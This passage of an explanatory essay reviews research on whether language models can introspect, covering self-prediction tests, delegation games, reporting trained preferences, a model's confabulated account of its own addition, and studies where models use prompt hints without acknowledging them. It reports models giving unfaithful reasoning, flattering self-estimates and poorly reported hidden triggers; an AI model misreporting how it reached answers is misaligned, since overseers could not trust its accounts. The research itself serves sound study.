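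Another clue is how well models predict the variation in their replies from run to run. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely reply to each prompt, so they didn't show these proportions. Yet on animal names, training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual proportions from 23 percentage points to about 9, while the observer's gap was still 21. A model that simulated its reply would also have access to the less likely candidates. But on ethical choices, the observer's predictions of Llama were better calibrated than Llama's own.

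A newer result is harder to explain by simulation alone. *Me, Myself, and π* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning in writing, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it can't merely have been simulating an immediate answer. But it may not have been anticipating its later reasoning either. After examining the activations of a different model, the researchers conjecture that asking a model for a prediction makes it consider the dilemma more broadly.

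Whether self-simulation counts as observing oneself depends on the definition. For self-observation, Binder and colleagues require a model to report a fact about itself that a stronger model with the same training data would not report, and self-simulation can meet that standard. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they don't think it involves second-order computation, since the model can work out a reply and use it without representing that reply as its own. Lindsey similarly thinks that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they process anything.

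A pocket calculator illustrates the objection. A slightly modified one could report the second digit of what it would normally display for 9 × 4 by computing 36 and showing only the 6. Its reports about itself would always be correct, but nobody would call this introspection.

But people may know some things about themselves in the same way. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's account, on which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Someone asked "Do you believe it will rain?" looks at the clouds. A person asked what they would order at a restaurant may imagine reading the menu. If that is self-knowledge, a model's simulation of its own reply seems to be self-knowledge too. Whether or not it is, a prediction made this way is not correct by accident, because a model that would have answered "Peru" instead of "Togo" would have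 predicted "e" instead of "o" as the second letter.

### Comparison with a near-identical model

An observer model from another company may predict a model's behaviour badly just because the two models are very different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this by including near-identical models. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training. Some were versions of the same model, OLMo, that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. (This is a different paper from the temperature study by Song, Lederman and colleagues.)

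The first experiment used pairs of sentences that were almost the same, except that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares how likely the model is to write each sentence:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the stated preference, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

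stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

They asked each question with the sentences in both orders and combined the results, so that any tendency to answer "1" would cancel out. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If a model can access its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-identical model.

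Models' stated preferences and their probabilities both favoured the grammatical sentence more often than chance, but the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than those of near-identical versions or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, and only by about 0.03.

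In the second experiment, models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia articles, news stories, nonsense sentences and strings of random words. Song and colleagues again found that a model's statements fitted similar models better than dissimilar ones, with no extra advantage for the model itself. The same was true among the largest models.

These findings are compatible with those of *Looking Inward*, mainly because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. Before that training, their models hardly beat the base rate either. A model may do most of the computation needed to predict its reply without having learned to use that computation when answering a question about itself. Training on thirty thousand examples could teach it to do so.

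Asking a model which sentence is better English also differs from asking what it would write. The model could answer the first question from what it has read about grammar, just as a person can recite a rule that they break whenever they speak.

Song and colleagues also object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar their models were. A near-identical copy of Llama, trained on the same examples, might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did. It probably would have if the self-simulation account is right, since a near-identical model that simulated itself would usually arrive at the same reply. Such a tie would show that Llama's access wasn't exclusive, but Llama's predictions would still depend on its own behaviour. The low correlations are therefore better evidence than the ties against self-simulation in untrained models, because the statements of models that simulated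 their own choices should have matched their own probabilities much more closely.

### Games that need no self-description

Animals can't describe what they know, so researchers test whether they act on it, for instance by letting them skip a question. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this approach for models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can predict which questions it would get right should answer those and pass the rest to the teammate. Ackerman had tested the models on the same questions beforehand, so he knew which ones each model could answer.

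A model could also succeed by skipping questions that look hard. To account for this, he calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the effects of other variables. These variables were topic, type of answer, human difficulty ratings where available, question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. For models that report token probabilities, he also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

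The remaining correlation between getting a question right and later choosing to answer it was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Many models had a statistically significant correlation on at least one of the four sets of questions, but few did on all four.

Being right is only a rough guide to how sure a model was. For models with token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also measured their uncertainty over the multiple-choice options in the earlier test:

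entropy = −(sum over options of p × log p)

Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it gives every option the same probability. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So at least some models' decisions varied with their own uncertainty, beyond what the surface cues could explain.

However, the cues often had as much influence, sometimes in the wrong direction. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models were better at. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them.

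Newer models generally did better in the game, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was the only model whose team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did poorly. GPT-5, like OpenAI's other models, tended not to delegate, so it may have had some sense of its chances without acting on it.

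Ackerman's Second Chance Game is closer to *Looking Inward*, because the model has to predict a particular answer. The model is given a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. Ackerman tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To change its answer deliberately, the model has to work out what it would have said.

Models also change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier answer had been lost. He then calculated

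score = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the real game would score 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model might also change its answers by guessing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in models that report token probabilities. A model that is only avoiding its first choice should tend to pick its second, without becoming less certain overall. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. He couldn't run all the checks on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which don't report token probabilities.

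GPT-4o passed without special training, although it had barely beaten the base rate at hypothetical questions, perhaps because avoiding an answer is easier than describing its second letter. But in every case, models were more likely to change the answers they had been less sure of. If they could reliably anticipate their answers, the ones they were sure of should have been the easiest to avoid, so their ability to anticipate them seems imperfect at best.

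### From single replies to habits

People who ask a model how it would behave usually want to know about its habits rather than a detail of a single reply, such as its second letter. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on behaviours such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, which were different exam subjects in the case of abandoning answers.

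They then asked the models to estimate these rates, both for themselves and for "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well the estimates correlated with a model's actual behaviour, averaged over models and tests.

| What the models saw | Model's estimates for itself | Model's estimates for AI agents in general | Other models' estimates for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
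| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI agents in general, or than other models' statements about themselves. On some tests, nearly all of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model, so similarity between models can't explain the result there. The newest models did no better than small ones at estimating from a description how often they would behave in a given way, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

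Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. When they had only a description, their estimates of their own harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar think a model can be trained to report a property of a single reply because the network computes that property while producing the reply. They think habits are harder to report because no single computation contains, for example, the rate at which a model gives way across hundreds of conversations. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

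Models may be better at describing tendencies that developers have deliberately trained into them. For the ordinary habits in this study, though, even a correct prediction can be a coincidence. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every exam subject. This was accurate for any subject where it never abandoned one, but it made the same prediction for the subjects where it did.

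## Can models describe preferences that training gave them?

A model's ordinary habits are hard to change, so the counterfactual test is hard to run on what the model says about them. Researchers can instead train a model to have a new habit, using examples that never describe the habit, and then ask the model about itself in a fresh conversation.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained models on choices such as a guaranteed sum of money against a 50% chance of a larger one. Some models learned to always take the risky option and others to always take the safe one, though the examples never labelled the options as risky or safe. Afterwards, the models could say whether they favoured risk or safety. Models trained to write insecure code likewise said that their code was insecure. The risk results are hard to reconcile with the simplest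 version of the accident claim, because a model that had merely learned to call itself cautious, as one might expect of an assistant, would have done so after either kind of training.

### One direction can be enough

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change to a network that would produce this effect. They used three of Betley and colleagues' settings: risky choices, insecure code, and a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a target word without using the word itself. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that alters the activations, and left the original network fixed.

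Their smallest adapter changed the activations in one layer, and only along a single direction, by an amount that could vary with the text. They also tried adding the same vector for every text. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The models are open and have 9 to 27 billion parameters, or 32 billion for code.

| Trained behaviour | Adapter in every layer | Adapter with one direction in one layer | Fixed direction |
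|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

These scores would mean little if the altered models output descriptions of any behaviour they were asked about, so Bozoukov and colleagues tested each direction with questions about the other behaviour. When they added the direction for risky choices and asked about code, only about 20% of the answers described insecure code. When they added the direction for insecure code and asked about risk, about 10% described a taste for risk. The two directions were also close to perpendicular, so the training doesn't seem to have switched on a general ability to describe oneself.

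*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such a small change is enough. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices and found that the adapter added nearly the same direction whatever text the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to be safe, the ten words whose probability this direction raised most included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for "reduce", as well as "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to safety. Wang and colleagues think the original model already represents concepts like caution and uses them in many tasks. In their view, training strengthens one of these concepts, which changes both the model's choices and its answers about itself.

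This explains how a model can describe a behaviour that no one described to it, but it also makes the description less impressive. If training has strengthened a model's concept of risk, the model might answer "risk" to any question that offers the word. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* allows that such a model may have learned something as broad as "everyone likes risks". Asking the model what its users prefer could test this. If it also called them risk-takers, its answer about itself would show little self-knowledge.

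Not every direction changes both behaviour and self-description. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played a card game and a balloon game, in which a player decides how far to pursue a reward at the risk of a loss. The models also filled in two questionnaires. Directions built from descriptions of personality, such as "seeks thrills and adventure", clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed how the models played. Directions built from a model's own play changed its play in all 16 tests but barely affected its questionnaire answers. Combining the two kinds of direction could usually make a model describe itself as cautious while it played recklessly, or the reverse.

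If someone can change a model's self-description without changing its behaviour, the description doesn't depend on the behaviour, at least in that case. A change in behaviour that leaves the self-description unchanged is weaker evidence against the description. A direction built from play in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so a model steered along it had hardly become a risk-taker in general, and its unchanged questionnaire answers may have been right. Betley and colleagues' method, as Wang and colleagues used it, trains on many different written scenarios, which makes the network more likely to adjust a general representation of risk.

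Models also do badly at reporting behaviour that they show only some of the time. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only if a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at saying whether it had such a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites earlier research that also found untrained self-reports severely limited when a behaviour is hidden behind a narrow trigger.

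### Preferences that nobody could guess

A one-word answer like "risk" is easy to get right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made luck much less likely by having models learn preferences that take five numbers to describe. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character then picks the option with the higher score:

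score = sum over attributes of (weight × scaled value)

The scaled value is 0 for the lowest value the attribute can take and 1 for the highest.

In an invented example, Robinson Crusoe is choosing between two tents that differ only in floor area and waterproofing. He gives floor area a weight of −100 and waterproofing a weight of 70. Tent A has scaled values of 0.2 for floor area and 0.6 for waterproofing, which contribute −20 + 42 = 22 to its score. Tent B has values of 0.8 and 0.9, which contribute −80 + 63 = −17. Crusoe picks tent A, which scores higher but is smaller and less waterproof. The model's training data includes the details of both tents and the answer "A", but never the weights.

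To find out what the model has learned, a tester has it choose from new pairs of tents, then uses logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explain its choices. In separate conversations, the tester asks the model how heavily it weighs each attribute when choosing for Crusoe. The table shows three reports the model might give.

| Attribute | Target weight | Weight inferred from choices | Good report | Common-sense report | Reversed report |
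|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 35 | 30 | −70 | −40 |
| Weight of the tent | −20 | −25 | 40 | −60 | 20 |
| Floor area | −100 | −100 | −80 | 60 | 100 |
| Waterproofing | 70 | 75 | 50 | 80 | −70 |
| Time to put up | 10 | 5 | −20 | −40 | −10 |
| Correlation of report with choices | | | 0.82 | −0.06 | −1.00 |

The common-sense report describes the tent most campers want, one that is cheap, light, roomy, dry and quick to put up. It doesn't help predict what this model will choose for Crusoe. Even the good report gets two of the five signs wrong, but it gets the strongest preferences right.

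Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character. The preference weights inferred from the models' new choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the target weights. The weights the models reported correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with those inferred from their choices. As a control, the researchers asked the original models the same questions before this training, and those reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' choices. The trained models therefore couldn't have got their answers from common sense. They also couldn't look back at their choices, because they had made them in other conversations.

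Because the researchers drew the weights at random, this is close to the counterfactual test. If they had drawn 100 instead of −100 for the weight a character gives to floor area, the model would have learned different choices and would probably have given a different report. But with a correlation of about 0.5, many of the individual reported weights are still badly wrong.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues measured in people choosing homes. The same training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had to infer preferences, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

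Some of this gain may come from learning how to use the scale. The model must rate "how heavily" it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. A model that strongly prefers quiet could answer 80 for noise, because noise has a large effect on its choices, or −80, because that effect is negative. Examples of correct reports would show which answer is expected, which would improve reports for new characters too, even if the model had no more information about its preferences than before.

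### Good choices, poor reports

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's network, so Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on choices for 100 characters with five attributes each. They never trained the models on reports.

Before this training, all but the smallest model could report their weights better than chance, presumably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. During training, models of every size quickly learned to choose by the random weights, eventually reaching a correlation of about 0.9 with the targets, but their reports got worse. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to recover.

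Atkinson and colleagues adjusted the training settings for this model and followed it for longer. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who tested only the choices at 1,000 steps would have seen a well-trained model and might have trusted its inaccurate reports.

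Nothing in the later training rewarded accurate reports. In this case, practice at choosing was enough to make the reports accurate, although they took far longer to become accurate than the choices did. This weakens the sceptical argument that models won't describe themselves accurately because no stage of training rewards it.

The delay doesn't always occur. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. The Qwen model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout when it could reason in writing first, perhaps because it could work through some imaginary choices. That result comes from a single run.

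The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations. They tended to report the reverse of their preferences, as in the last column of the Crusoe table but less extremely. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why. Chance and common sense probably don't explain it, because neither would consistently get random weights backwards. The reports seem to depend on the preferences even though they are wrong about them, so anyone who knew about the reversal could learn something from a report by changing its signs.

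### Where the network stores the preference

The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers. When it chooses between two tents, it only has to favour "A" or "B" at the very end, so a preference stored in a late layer can still affect the choice. The model has to put the preference into words to report it as a number, and the layers that do this may come earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that those layers can't use a preference stored too late.

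They tested this by removing the adapter from more and more layers, both forwards from the first and backwards from the last, and watching when the choices and reports stopped matching the targets. The change came five or six layers earlier in the version of the model with accurate reports than in the version with poor ones. Accurate and inaccurate Gemma models differed in the same way. But three times as much training could have moved the preference and improved the reports for unrelated reasons.

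A second experiment deals with this by controlling where the model can store what it learns. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it chose well but its reports were inaccurate. When they trained it again and allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and its reports were much more accurate. Training fewer layers can't alone explain the improvement, because when they allowed changes only in later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative.

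The location of a preference therefore affects whether the model can report it. Atkinson and colleagues haven't explained why longer training moves the preference to earlier layers in the larger model. They speculate that the 14-billion-parameter model has an accurate version of the preference in early layers and a misleading one in later layers, and that the smaller models have only the misleading one. This would explain the reversed reports, but they haven't tested it.

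### Judging a report without reading it

A tester can check a model's report about tents against the model's choices, but for many reports that people care about, there is nothing to check against. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for a sign of accurate reporting.

They started from the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one with poor reports and one with accurate reports. They added a very small adapter to each and trained it on a single new character, using the same data for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to the numbers in the model's reports. They then calculated how similar the two sets of contributions were, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

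The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked there in accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in inaccurate ones. Accurate reporters seem to use much the same stored information to choose and to report, while inaccurate reporters seem to choose using information that they don't use to report.

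These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than models that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The measure can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Scores vary so much within each group that a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time, assuming the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves. Every accurate reporter came from the version with longer training, so some other difference between the two versions could have produced the gap in scores. Within the less-trained version, characters with more similar contributions tended to have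 more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 and could plausibly be almost zero.

The measure is still useful for thinking about reports that are accurate by accident. Some models reported accurately even though their similarity was low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but doesn't come from whatever guides its choices. Its answers would look the same as those of a model with grounded reports. However, they don't treat low similarity as a reliable sign that a report is ungrounded, so it is only weak evidence of confabulation.

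### Memory or observation?

A model trained on choices may report its preferences accurately without observing them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training a model to take risks may also separately teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped seeking risk, it would still report being risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues had also suggested that the behaviour and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

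Imagine a shop whose head office sends one copy of the price list to the till and another to the clerk. The clerk quotes every price correctly without looking at the till, but will be wrong if somebody reprograms only the till. In another shop, the till and the clerk use the same list, so any change to it affects both, although this clerk doesn't look at the till either.

If head office had set different prices, both clerks would have quoted different prices. In that sense neither is right by accident, and the same is true of models whose reports change with their training. But if only the till's prices had changed, the first clerk would still have quoted the old ones. Morris and Plunkett care about this difference because a stored description can cover only the situations that training prepared the model for, while a report that depends on the model's current state is more likely to stay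 accurate in new ones.

In Atkinson and colleagues' accurate 32-billion-parameter model, many of the same parts matter for choosing and reporting, which suggests that both rely largely on one record of the model's preferences. Other models may have separate records. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. This narrow training made the models harmful in general. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage.

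The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose after the bad training and fell after the good training. After the good training, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-sized model became much less harmful, but the two smaller ones stayed fairly harmful while describing themselves as much improved. This would be expected if the good training had changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour.

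The comparison has two weaknesses. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, so it can stay high even if a model has become less harmful on average. A model trained to give wrong answers might also call itself harmful only because that is the wrong answer to the question. But the code models weren't trained to answer questions wrongly, and their self-ratings averaged 0.36, which is lower but still well above the original models' ratings of close to 0.

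Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether their models introspect. Training a model to choose by certain weights may also make it tend to report those weights, without introspection. An observer who saw enough of the choices could also work out the weights, as the researchers did, so accurate reports don't show that the model has privileged access to them. Accurate reports could still save someone from having to collect the choices.

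### Whose preferences are they?

The preferences in the tent example are Robinson Crusoe's, and a model can have information about a character without having any about itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the hypothetical example of a model writing Spider-Man's lines, first when a reporter asks him about his values and then when the Green Goblin proposes that they rule the town together. His answers would be consistent because the model would use the same idea of Spider-Man for both, which requires no introspection.

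The essay suggests that the assistant may be another such character. Training on risky choices would change the model's idea of the assistant, and that idea would shape both the assistant's choices and its description of itself. This seems plausible, and it fits well with the finding that one direction can change both. But the description still wouldn't be an accident, because it would be based on the same idea that causes the behaviour.

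Training one model on 100 characters installs 500 random weights, which makes a run of correct reports by chance very unlikely. But describing characters may be easier than describing oneself, because the name "Macbeth" appears in both the training examples and the question, and could help the model retrieve the right preferences. Blandfort and Pawar's questions about models' ordinary habits contained no such cue.

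Real preferences are also more complicated than these. A model's tendency to flatter people, for example, may depend on the topic, the user's mood and the rest of the conversation, and no one could write it down as five weights that add up. Even in this simple setting, training on choices doesn't reliably produce accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues picked the settings for their 32-billion-parameter model from 15 candidates, partly because those settings led to accurate reports. When they tried 15 configurations across two sizes of Gemma 4, only some runs of the larger model combined good choices with accurate reports. In all the other runs with good choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower.

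## Can models say how they reached an answer?

When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have affected that answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model rereads it while writing. But the text doesn't show the computation that produces each word of the reasoning and the answer. Both the explanation and the reasoning can therefore leave out or misdescribe what produced the answer.

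### Adding 36 and 59

For one simple sum, researchers have both a fairly detailed picture of the computation and the model's own account of it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated parts of the network with features, which are components that respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, Haiku worked along two paths at once:

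1. One path estimated the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led, through a memorised table of one-digit sums, to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combined to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers had told Haiku to answer in one word. When they asked how it got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same features behind the 95, none of which carries a 1.

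This is a much clearer case of confabulation than Replit's "panicked" agent, because researchers could check Haiku's explanation. Haiku had no written working to consult, and the obvious source of its false account is the many people who have explained addition this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating such explanations, but learns to do them through a separate process that shapes the network directly. If so, there is no reason for the model's explanation to match its method.

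Part of the explanation is true, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9. But a model that had memorised that 36 + 59 is 95 would probably have given the same explanation, though nobody has tested this. That suggests even the true part was correct by accident.

The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of what the network was doing, so it could have missed a carrying step. But the table of one-digit sums seems to be real. Haiku also uses the table to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

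One could also defend Haiku's explanation because people who ask "how did you get that?" often want to be shown that the answer is right, and the school method does show that. But the explanation would mislead someone who wanted to know how Haiku adds.

### Hints that models don't mention

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand a trace, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most researchers use a quicker method. They add something to the prompt that could change the answer, check that it did, and look for any mention of it in the model's reasoning.

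In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models' prompts, for instance by making the answers in the worked examples follow a pattern. This changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention the bias.

Two years later, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty.

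Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table covers five kinds of hint. (The sixth only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.)

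| What the prompt said | Share of used hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints they used overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Most of the apparent rise since 2025 probably comes from differences between the tests. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, it scored 74.8%, compared with 39% before. Unless the company hosting it had updated it, the model was the same, so the difference must come from the test. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues did, and a broader definition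 of acknowledgement.

Comparisons within Young's study are fairer and suggest some improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its predecessor, QwQ-32B. But these are only two pairs, and the models in each pair differ in more than age. Young tested no closed models, so it is unclear whether newer Claude models disclose more about how they reached an answer than 3.7 Sonnet does.

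The share also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. Young scored the same responses a second way, counting a hint as acknowledged if the reasoning contained certain phrases and leaving only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, this raised the share from 53.9% to 97.3%. Sonnet had been told to look for reasoning that depended on the hint, so the models had presumably often mentioned the professor without saying that the professor's opinion determined their answer.

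The final answers are less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. Another possible explanation is that a short answer to an exam question doesn't normally list everything that influenced it. Under either explanation, a final answer that omits the hint is poor evidence that the model lacks information about the hint's influence.

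### Did the hint matter?

Young counted only the cases where a hint had changed the answer, as did Chen and colleagues. A model that always mentioned the hint would score 100% on such a test, so a tester also needs cases where the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues collected cases of both kinds. They used exam questions with hints like Young's, and Reddit posts in which the writer asks who was in the wrong and the user adds an opinion. They ran each prompt ten times with the hint and ten times without, and kept only cases where the model's answer agreed with the hint. In half of these cases, the hint made that answer more frequent by at least 50 percentage points. In the other half, it changed the frequency by 15 points or less.

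They then showed the model its own response and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. In a separate test, they asked why it had given that answer and checked whether it attributed the answer to the hint. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an observer, answered the same questions. The table gives the tracking score, counting "yes, the hint mattered" as the "yes" reply.

| Who answers | "Would it change?", opinions | "Would it change?", exams | "Why?", opinions | "Why?", exams |
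|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In almost every case, the small Qwen model said that its answer would change, so anyone who counted only the cases where the hint had mattered would have judged it perfectly candid. The large model never said this about the opinions. Both models were right about the opinions half the time, but only by chance.

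Opus usually did much better, although it had only the text. It is a stronger model, and on the exam questions it could also get some cases right just by knowing the subject. This is because the hint sometimes pointed to the correct answer, and a model is more likely to give a correct answer without help than a wrong one. On the Reddit posts, Opus attributed the models' judgments to the user's opinion every time, which is no better than never doing so.

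These Qwen models had no training for the task, and they answered without writing out any reasoning first. The large model's 0.35 on exams shows that its explanations had some connection to the facts, but an outsider did at least as well in every column.

### Causes that nobody planted

A planted hint is an unusually simple cause. To study more natural ones, Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model picks out an unexpected behaviour that is common among them. That model then edits the prompt in various ways, collects new responses and measures how much each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour. These measurements show whether claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour" are true.

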